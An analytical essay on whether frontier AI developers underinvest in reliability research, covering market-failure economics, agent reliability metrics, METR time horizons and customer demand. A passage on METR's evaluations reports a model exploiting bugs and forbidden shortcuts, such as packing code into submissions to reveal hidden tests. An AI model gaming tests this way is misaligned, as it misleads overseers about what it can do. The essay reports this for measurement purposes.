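# Do frontier AI developers underinvest in reliability research? The market-failure argument and how to test it

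## What the claim says and the economics behind it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies spend heavily on capability, meaning how hard a task a model can do at all, and they raise it largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training. Economists and policy groups commonly claim that these companies spend too little on reliability research. This research develops methods or knowledge that make AI systems perform more consistently and predictably, limit the damage when they fail, or let someone verify such properties by proof, testing or audit. Proponents of the claim blame incentives more than negligence, arguing that even a well-run developer pursuing its own interest would leave worthwhile research undone.

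Suppose a developer has a large block of computing power and several dozen senior researchers free for the next two years. It could use them for a larger training run and sell a stronger model within the year. Or it could spend the two years developing a verification method, such as one that puts a trustworthy upper limit on how often an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) will delete data it had no permission to touch. The method would help hospitals and banks, the people whose records they hold, and every rival able to copy it. If the developer chooses the training run, that might be a market failure or a sound decision, depending on what each project would have cost and who would have gained.

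Time is part of the trade-off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei was writing about severe failures of very powerful models, whereas deleted records are an everyday error. The economics differ because customers notice everyday errors and can take their money elsewhere, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought anything.

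### How developers pay for research

Frontier developers get money from customers, investors and, increasingly, their own suppliers. Anthropic is the easiest to observe because it listed its shares in November 2026. Before that, venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies had funded the AI race (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). The listing raised $81.3 billion. A private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

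Computing power was Anthropic's largest cost in 2025, at $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The company uses the same capacity to develop models and to run them for customers, and must book much of it years before it knows what customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Researchers are a shared resource too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei said the talent behind the most capable systems would have to turn even more towards checking that those systems are safe.

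A reliability project therefore costs a developer salaries, electricity and whatever the same chips and people would have earned elsewhere. Cash looks like less of a constraint than chips and people, at least at Anthropic, which held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026.

Not every developer is legally bound to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors can therefore fund unprofitable research, though they are not obliged to fund any particular project.

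### Private return, social return and market failure

The private return on an investment is the gain to the firm that makes it, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including that firm. A firm funds a project when its own benefit exceeds the cost, so it passes over projects that would lose it money even if their total benefit to society exceeds the cost. A market failure occurs when firms pursuing their own interest leave such net gains unrealised.

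Invented figures for the verification project show how this works.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of the project | 200 |
| Benefit to the developer (extra sales, fewer costly failures) | 150 |
| Benefit to rivals that reuse the method, and to customers beyond what they pay | 120 |
| Harm avoided among outsiders | 80 |
| Total benefit | 350 |

The developer turns the project down because it would lose $50 million, and society forgoes a net gain of $150 million. If stronger demand from hospitals raised the developer's own benefit to $210 million, it would fund the work, even though others would still get their $200 million in benefits without paying. If the developer's benefit stayed at $150 million and everyone else's came to only $40 million, the total of $190 million would be less than the $200 million cost, and nobody ought to fund the project.

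Economists call the share of an investment's total benefit that the investor can capture its appropriability. In the table it is 150/350, or about 43 per cent. If *a* is this share, *B* the total benefit and *C* the cost, the firm invests when *aB* exceeds *C*, so the market failure covers every project with *B* between *C* and *C/a*. With a cost of $200 million and a share of 43 per cent, that range runs from $200 million to about $467 million. With a share of 80 per cent, it would end at $250 million.

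If the training run would have earned the developer a net $60 million on the same chips and staff, the verification project must bring in more than $260 million before the developer prefers it. Forgoing the run is also a loss to society, but that loss may be more than $60 million, because rivals learn from the run and customers gain, or less, because much of the revenue would have been taken from a competitor. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the standard case that firms investing heavily in AI still tend to underinvest relative to what is best for society, because their research benefits others. This applies to capability research too, so spillovers alone cannot establish that developers favor it over reliability research more than is best for society.

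Besides accepting or rejecting individual projects, developers decide how much to spend. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the usual benchmark from the economics of accidents, under which care is efficient when the cost of a little more precaution equals the resulting gain in social welfare. Applied to research, this benchmark defines a socially optimal amount of spending, and the underinvestment gap is the difference between that amount and what firms spend.

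### Three weaker claims

It is easy to slide into the market-failure claim from statements that do not support it.

One reading of the claim is that spending on reliability is small. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, roughly one in eight. That share may be too low, about right or too high, because the count doesn't show what another paper would have been worth or who would have benefited.

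Another is that models are unreliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They list this as a gap in scientific understanding, separately from market failures. Even firms that spent the right amount on a very hard problem would sell unreliable products for a while.

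The last is that more research would be good. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is part of an effort to make investment in safety research keep pace with advances in capability. The *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) comes closer to an economic argument. It describes some research areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk", and 52 of its 53 experts named at least one direction that was both important and tractable. But a tractable project can still cost more than it yields, and companies may already fund projects that are worth their cost. The market-failure claim is true only if there are projects whose benefits to society exceed their costs but which firms reject because too little of the benefit reaches them.

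### The argument in five premises

The full argument combines five mechanisms.

1. Benefits leak to others. Rivals can use a verification method that they did not pay for, which makes the benefit to them a spillover. Some findings come close to being public goods: one party can use them without reducing them for others, and others are hard to exclude.
2. Harm falls on outsiders. When a system fails, part of the damage may reach people who are neither the developer nor its customer. Economists call this third-party harm a negative externality. The developer can ignore it unless a court, a regulator or its own conscience intervenes.
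3. Rivals punish delay. A developer that spends two years on verification risks losing customers and staff to competitors that do not.
4. Investors discount late payoffs. The investor horizon is how far ahead investors count returns when they value a company, and basic reliability research may pay off beyond it.
5. Past spending ties firms to scaling. Chips, contracts and expertise suit one approach, and switching becomes costly even if another would have been better from the start. This state is called lock-in.

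Each premise can hold or fail independently of the others. A monopolist with patient owners could still neglect harm to outsiders, and a developer whose product could hurt only its own customers might still decline research that competitors would copy. A premise can also be true without causing a market failure. Premise 4 causes one only if investors discount the future more steeply than society should. If the benefits in the table arrived only after ten years, a discount rate of 10 per cent would reduce the developer's $150 million to about $58 million, but it would also reduce the total from $350 million to about $135 million, which is below the cost. The delay would then be a good reason to decline the project.

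The fifth premise also needs care. A sunk cost is money already spent that can't be recovered, and a firm that reasons well ignores it. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Binding contracts like these leave less room for other plans, but they mainly commit the company to computing, which can be used for reliability experiments as well as larger training runs.

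Anthropic's prospectus offers evidence on both sides of the argument about rivalry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants the whole industry to move together. Yet The Indian Express reports that, according to the same prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay shows that rivalry does not dictate every decision, but not how many projects rivalry has prevented.

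### The counter-claim: customers already pay

The main reply is that customers want reliable systems, so developers already earn money by supplying them. A developer whose agent wipes a client's database may lose the client. Large buyers have leverage. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its big clients had no long-term contract. A developer that could demonstrate dependability could also win sales in markets where failures cause harm. New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in such settings has sharply limited its productive impact.

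Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up their sales. An indemnity makes the developer bear part of the losses from failures, which gives it a financial reason to prevent them. But they also consider the uncertainty itself a market failure, because buyers cannot measure the risks they face. A hospital, for example, will not pay much extra for a dependable model if it cannot tell which models are dependable.

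*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model that partly supports each side. In it, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates its fees with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms bear the direct cost of accidents, but the provider also gains from a safer language model because a more valuable product earns higher fees.

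In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider, however, may invest less than would be best for industry profit or market welfare, because the fees do not fully compensate it for the gains it creates. Tsoy considers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk. The main model has a single provider, so the result does not depend on rivalry between frontier developers. The paper is theoretical and has no spending data, but it shows how customers can pay for reliability and still pay the developer too little.

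The counter-claim is strongest for failures that quickly and visibly hurt paying customers. Writing about accidents in general, Trout similarly concludes that market forces supplement legal liability for product accidents and small risks, but discipline firms far less when a catastrophe harms people outside the transaction.

### How official and policy sources state the claim

Bengio and colleagues argue that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between company incentives and the socially best level of risk mitigation. Private actors have less reason to invest in safety measures when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Because many harms fall on third parties, companies may also lack sufficient incentive to fund research that would reduce them. Their example is a system that lets people create non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms victims in ways the product's price does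 not reflect. They add that firms that invest heavily in mitigation may lose ground to faster competitors, and that it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Their argument is essentially premises 2 and 3 applied to risk mitigation as a whole, not just to reliability research, and they do not estimate the size of the shortfall.

The third premise has a longer history. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that competitive pressure can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they would without competition. But what a firm would invest without rivals may not be what is best for society, so this comparison does not by itself show underinvestment.

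Later versions of the argument are often blunter. In heise online's *economic researchers complain about market failure in generative AI*, Dominik Rehse of ZEW, a German economic research institute, says generative AI has a market failure because developers earn from more powerful models without bearing the cost of their social risks. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) contends that private returns favour speed and market share while social returns depend on resilience, though it is more about preparing for crises than making models reliable. The Federation of American Scientists expects the market to underinvest in research that is experimental or has no immediate commercial use, and wants the US government to speed up work on assurance and security.

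Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* makes the most direct case for public money. The group calls the science of AI assurance a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough. It blames market pressure, rivalries among executives, uncertain research returns and geopolitics, but it also names a separate obstacle, which is that the research is exceptionally difficult. Public funding can bring about good projects that firms reject because others would collect the benefits. But if the research is so difficult that nobody yet knows which projects would work, the money would pay for exploration, with a much less certain return.

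## What reliability is, and whether it has kept pace with capability

Whether worthwhile reliability projects go unfunded depends partly on what counts as reliability and how far today's models fall short of it. Engineers in older industries define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job for a set length of time, in stated conditions, without breaking down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why this definition does not transfer easily to AI agents. It assumes an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. But an agent can reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and it will encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers did not foresee.

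The team, based at Princeton, instead measures four properties that recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants:

- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
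- Bounded harm: how limited the damage is when it does fail. The team calls this property safety.

Deliberate attacks fall outside the scheme. So do uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the surrounding infrastructure than on the agent.

### How to measure each property

To measure consistency, the team runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

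Two agents can both succeed on 80% of attempts but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. Agent B has an 80% chance on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An operator can learn which tasks A fails and give them to a person, but B might fail at any task. If each agent tries a randomly chosen task five times, B succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but succeeds all five times only 33% of the time. For A, both figures are 80%. A test that counts any success in five attempts therefore favours B, while a bank that needs the right result every time should prefer A.

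An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. The two measures are also not fully independent, since raising B's chance of success on every task to 95% would lift its consistency to 0.81. Small samples overstate an erratic agent's consistency. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because chance alone makes B look more consistent on some tasks than it is.

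Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change that should not matter. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as written and 60% after someone rewords them without changing their meaning, its robustness to rewording is 60/80, or 0.75. The team calculates similar ratios for faults in the agent's tools and for changes of format, such as a new date format in an airline database.

Calibration is one measure of predictability. A well-calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and the score falls as the gap between confidence and success widens. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The team therefore also measures discrimination, the probability that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it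 failed.

Rabanser and colleagues score bounded harm as 1 minus the probability of breaking a rule times the average severity of the violations. Severity runs from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for grave ones. An agent that breaks rules in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.95, and so does an agent that breaks them in 5% of tasks, gravely every time. They keep harm out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the harm score can hide them too, since it is the same for these two agents.

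### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, and to finish 99% of the time it needs 99.99% per step. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore more than doubles the agent's success rate on the long task, but raises its score on a benchmark of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

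The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents that check their own work can do better than this, but they can also do worse if an early mistake in their notes carries into every later step. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions as an open question, since existing benchmarks mostly cover episodes lasting minutes. Human supervision also affects reliability, because a programmer who reviews each suggestion can catch a bad one before it takes effect.

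### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that people answer correctly more than 90% of the time but require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, simulated customers ask for bookings, changes and refunds, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

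Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reran the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with altered data formats, and with simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of tool calls. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, searched the records for rule violations.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The team suggests that the airline tasks' fixed tools and rules may make consistent behaviour easier.

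The properties did not all improve equally. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, although the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Recent models also broke rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare.

Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Across runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and on GAIA their use of computing resources varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Discrimination, the ability of models to tell their successes from their failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

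Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but they varied a good deal in their sensitivity to rewording. The fault test may have been too gentle. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls.

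The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and scores on two of the three robustness measures were already so high that they had little room to rise. Part of the slow progress is a ceiling effect, so the results for consistency and discrimination are more informative than the total. A different weighting would have given a different trend, and the team acknowledges that its choice of weights is subjective.

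Two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task moves accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might produce a different profile. Comparisons between older and newer models are also less reliable because the team could not control sampling randomness equally for all of them. It set randomness to zero where it could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer that setting. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from randomness that the team had switched off in older ones.

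### Task horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, approaches the question through task length in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

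In a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's results for two OpenAI models on its older set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

A model may have a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task but reach an 80% chance only on tasks of 25 minutes. Part of this gap follows from how the horizons are calculated. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the success curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* the task length and *b* the steepness of the curve, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)*ᵇ*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*b*. Two models with the same *b* therefore have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons, however capable they are.

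The steepness can differ between models because METR estimates it from the data, as the forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes. But each model's 50% and 80% horizons are still points on one fitted curve, not separate measurements. Extending these curves to 99% success gives a horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 35 seconds for o3, which would rank the stronger model lower. Such figures are too fragile to use. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on choices of method. It expects progress at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends look alike, but that similarity is weak evidence when both horizons come from the same curve.

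A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of a given length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. That pattern scores at least 0.67 on the Princeton consistency formula. Much of the gap between the horizons arises because some tasks are harder for the model than others of the same length.

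The tests are now too easy to measure newer models well. When METR (2026) released its current suite in January, it warned that few of the tasks were still too hard for the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A commenter in a forum thread, *METR Time Horizons*, remarked that the 50% and 80% horizons seemed to be diverging after moving together, but with intervals this wide, it is hard to tell a real divergence from noise.

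Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts. For example, the model had packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

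Company data may eventually be more useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on AI forecasts, Naam argues that between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with automatic scoring tend to leave out. METR has likewise found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Such slow growth could come from limited capability as well as poor reliability, so it doesn't show which is lagging.

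### Does capability bring reliability for free?

Separate reliability research might be unnecessary if better models make fewer mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely claim full confidence. But they reply that models remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. This reply is less convincing for a company that wants the same simple job done every day. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each task already scores 0.96 for consistency, and such a company could wait for a better model. A company that assigns harder work with every new release will keep giving its agents tasks they can't do reliably.

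In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a broader version of the objection on an earlier generation of models. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their capability ranking. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%. The title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

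Other properties did not consistently improve with capability. More capable models were somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and clearly more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer. The result for calibration depended on the measure. A direct measure of the gap between confidence and success had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy, while the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome, had a correlation of 95.5%.

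The Brier score behaves this way because it combines calibration with accuracy. Suppose an agent always states its true average success rate but can't tell which tasks it will fail. On the Princeton team's scale, where 1 is best, it scores 0.84 when it solves 80% of tasks and 0.95 when it solves 95%, though it is no better at spotting its own errors. Rabanser and colleagues use this score as their overall measure of predictability, so rising accuracy alone should have raised their reliability total. This makes the small gain more striking.

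The later results fit Ren's finding that some properties need work of their own. Calibration was nearly unrelated to capability in 2024 and has since improved a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for it, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. Compliance with rules has improved too, though not everywhere. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The prompts in a test can influence how often a model cheats, so this comparison does not show a general trend.

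Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether consistency and discrimination are hard to improve or developers have not yet concentrated on them. Only the second explanation would suggest underinvestment, and only if the missing work would be worth its cost.

### Kinds of reliability research

Reliability research overlaps with capability research in two ways. Scaling may improve a reliability property as a by-product, which makes separate research on that property less valuable. Or research on the property may itself make models more capable, which gives developers their own reason to fund it. Ren's correlations are mainly relevant to the first overlap, because they show which scores are higher in stronger models but provide little evidence of what a given research project would add to capability. The right-hand column below is therefore a judgement, informed by those correlations where they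 exist.

| Kind of research | What it is for | Does it also raise capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Making stated confidence match actual success | Little |
| Robustness to ordinary variation | Coping with rewording, faults and unfamiliar inputs | Often |
| Robustness to attack | Resisting inputs designed to cause failure | Little |
| Interpretability | Understanding a model's internal workings | Unclear |
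| Formal verification | Proving that a system meets a stated requirement | Little |
| Evaluation methods | Measuring how often and how badly systems fail | Indirectly |

The claim that frontier developers underinvest in reliability research is strongest for work that does little to improve their own models, because they must justify its cost by other benefits.

Whether robustness improves with capability depends on the kind of robustness. In Ren's data, more capable models scored higher on collections of difficult text written to fool older models, with a correlation of 81.5% for one collection, but they were not more resistant to jailbreaks. Making a system cope with unfamiliar conditions also tends to make it more useful. The usual example is a self-driving car, which is both more robust and more capable if it can handle more kinds of road and weather. But a defence against a specially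 designed attack may not improve a product's ordinary performance at all.

There is less evidence on interpretability. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their analysis because it lacked well-established benchmarks. Understanding why a model fails could help engineers build a stronger one or help an auditor reject a dangerous one. The New Lines Institute report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) gives the opacity of large neural networks as one reason the assurance techniques for conventional software do not carry over to them.

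Formal verification offers the strongest guarantees but is the most technically difficult approach. Proving something about a whole language model requires an exact statement of what it should do, and nobody knows how to write one for open-ended work. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a more modest approach, in which engineers wrap the unverified model in a small component that they can verify. The wrapper might, for example, block any attempt to delete files outside a permitted folder. This would make the agent safer but no better at its task, and would sometimes stop it from doing something useful.

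Carchidi would go further and change the underlying technology. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, for safety-critical uses. It is still uncertain whether this approach would produce dependable general-purpose systems. If it did, it might also raise capability, and part of the work would then belong with ordinary product development.

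To claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time on a given kind of task, a tester needs about 59 independent runs without a failure. For a success rate of at least 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000. The tests must also vary so that developers don't tune their agents to a fixed set, and someone has to repeat them as models and tools change. Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that generate fresh variations automatically. They also argue that such testing speeds up model development because developers can see where their agents fail. This gives developers a private reason to build good tests, even if they have much less reason to share them.

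## How far customers pay developers for reliability

The main reply to the underinvestment claim is that customers already pay for reliability. If they do, a developer should be able to profit from reducing errors. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to process 1,000 refunds a month. The agent saves $5 of staff time on each refund, but it gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the retailer $100. The retailer saves $5,000 a month and loses $2,000 to mistakes, so the agent is worth $3,000 a month to it. Halving the error rate would raise that to $4,000, so the developer could charge up to $1,000 more a month, or keep its price and win retailers from a rival. If 10,000 such retailers used the agent, the improvement could bring in up to $120 million a year.

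Customers can gain more from reliability than the direct cost of the mistakes it prevents. A retailer that can't tell an AI agent's good refunds from its bad ones may pay someone to check them all, and at $4 a check this would use up most of the saving from using the agent. If the agent were reliable enough to work unchecked, the retailer could hand over the whole job. A developer that wanted only profit would therefore keep assigning researchers to reliability until they could earn it more money on other work.

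### What users report

In December 2025, a version of Anthropic's Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries. Unreliability was their most common concern, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Problems such as hallucinations (plausible false statements), fake citations or the burden of checking answers were mentioned by 26.7%. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, followed by loss of human autonomy at 21.9%.

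Anthropic also compared five benefits of AI with five matching harms. Decision-making was the only area where more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. While 22% said that AI helped them decide, 37% said that its unreliability hindered them, and about four in five of those had experienced this themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions. People evidently keep using models they have found unreliable, so the threat of lost sales is weaker than one might expect from the complaints.

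Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, and many of them had a bigger concern than unreliability. Worry about jobs predicted their overall attitude to AI better than worry about unreliability did. All were active users, so the survey missed anyone who had already given up on AI because of its errors. Stating a worry also doesn't show that someone would pay to reduce it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that the most common fears were job loss, at 64%, and cognitive dependency, at 56%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, but frequent users have probably experienced more errors than the general public, and they are the ones whose spending developers depend on.

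### How clients' demand reaches the developer

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product, so their demand for reliability affects the developer only through what that company will pay. Tsoy models a market with one provider and several competing clients. The provider first chooses how much safety training data, *n*, to collect for the shared AI model, then negotiates a fee with each client separately. Each client decides how much training data of its own, *k*, to add, and then how much to produce. At every step, each company knows what happened before and maximises its own profit. Safety here covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes.

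A client's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *k* is the number of the client's own data points and *n* is the number of the provider's. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when training is minimal, and β describes how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data transfers to a client's particular job. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points do as much good as 100 of the client's own.

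Each client adds data until another data point would cost more than it saves. The client therefore has a target for total effective data and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the target is 200 and the provider's data is worth 50, the client adds 150.

Competition raises this target. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. The rivals lose that business, so the industry gains less than the client does. The size of this effect depends on γ, which measures how similar the clients' products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five clients, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that clients aim for about 53% more effective data than would maximise the industry's profit. The best target for the market as a whole, which includes consumers' gains from lower prices and higher output, is still about 3.5% above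 the one that clients choose. With closer competition, such as γ = 0.8, clients would exceed that target too.

The provider's incentive is weaker. As long as clients are adding data of their own, more data from the provider does not make the final product safer. It saves all the clients the expense of collecting some data themselves, but the provider receives only part of that saving through its fees. In this range, the ratio of its investment to the level that would maximise industry profit is

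*n*\*/*n*ₒₚₜ = (φ*Mq*\*/*B*)^(1/(1−ρ))

- *n*\* is the amount of data the provider chooses, and *n*ₒₚₜ is the amount that would be best for the industry.
- φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1.
- *M* is the number of consumers, and *q*\* is how much each would buy from one client if the model were perfectly trained, so *Mq*\* is that client's output.
- *B* is the profit a client loses for each dollar added to its fee per unit of output.
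- ρ is again how well the provider's data transfers.

Under a subscription, a dollar in fees costs the client a dollar, so *B* equals *Mq*\*. Per-token fees, which charge for each piece of text the model processes, cost the client more than a dollar per dollar of fees, because they make each extra sale more expensive and so lead the client to sell less. With *m* clients, *B* is then *Mq*\* times 2(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1))]. For five clients and γ = 0.5, that multiplier is 7/6.

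If φ and ρ are also 0.5, the provider invests 0.5² = 25% of the industry's best level under subscriptions and (0.5 × 6/7)² = 18% under per-token fees. The squaring comes from diminishing returns. When ρ is 0.5, a provider that receives half the benefit of its data collects a quarter as much as one that receives all of it.

These percentages don't measure the harm done. Suppose a data point costs the provider $1 and a client $40, and each client has a target of 200.

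| | Best for industry | Subscription | Per-token fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data points | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,837 |
| Their value in client data points | 100 | 50 | 43 |
| Data points each client adds | 100 | 150 | 157 |
| Total effective data per client | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Industry's total spending on data | $30,000 | $32,500 | $33,300 |

Under per-token fees, the provider invests 82% too little, which raises the industry's costs by 11% and leaves safety unchanged. The clients would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has already invested. Tsoy finds that legally requiring a moderate minimum investment from the provider would increase industry profit in this situation.

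Safety stays the same only because customers can replace the developer's work. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it may not be able to improve the underlying model's ability to recognise its own mistakes, and it can't study the model's internal workings if the developer gives it no access to them. When only the developer can do the work and it invests too little, the final product is less reliable.

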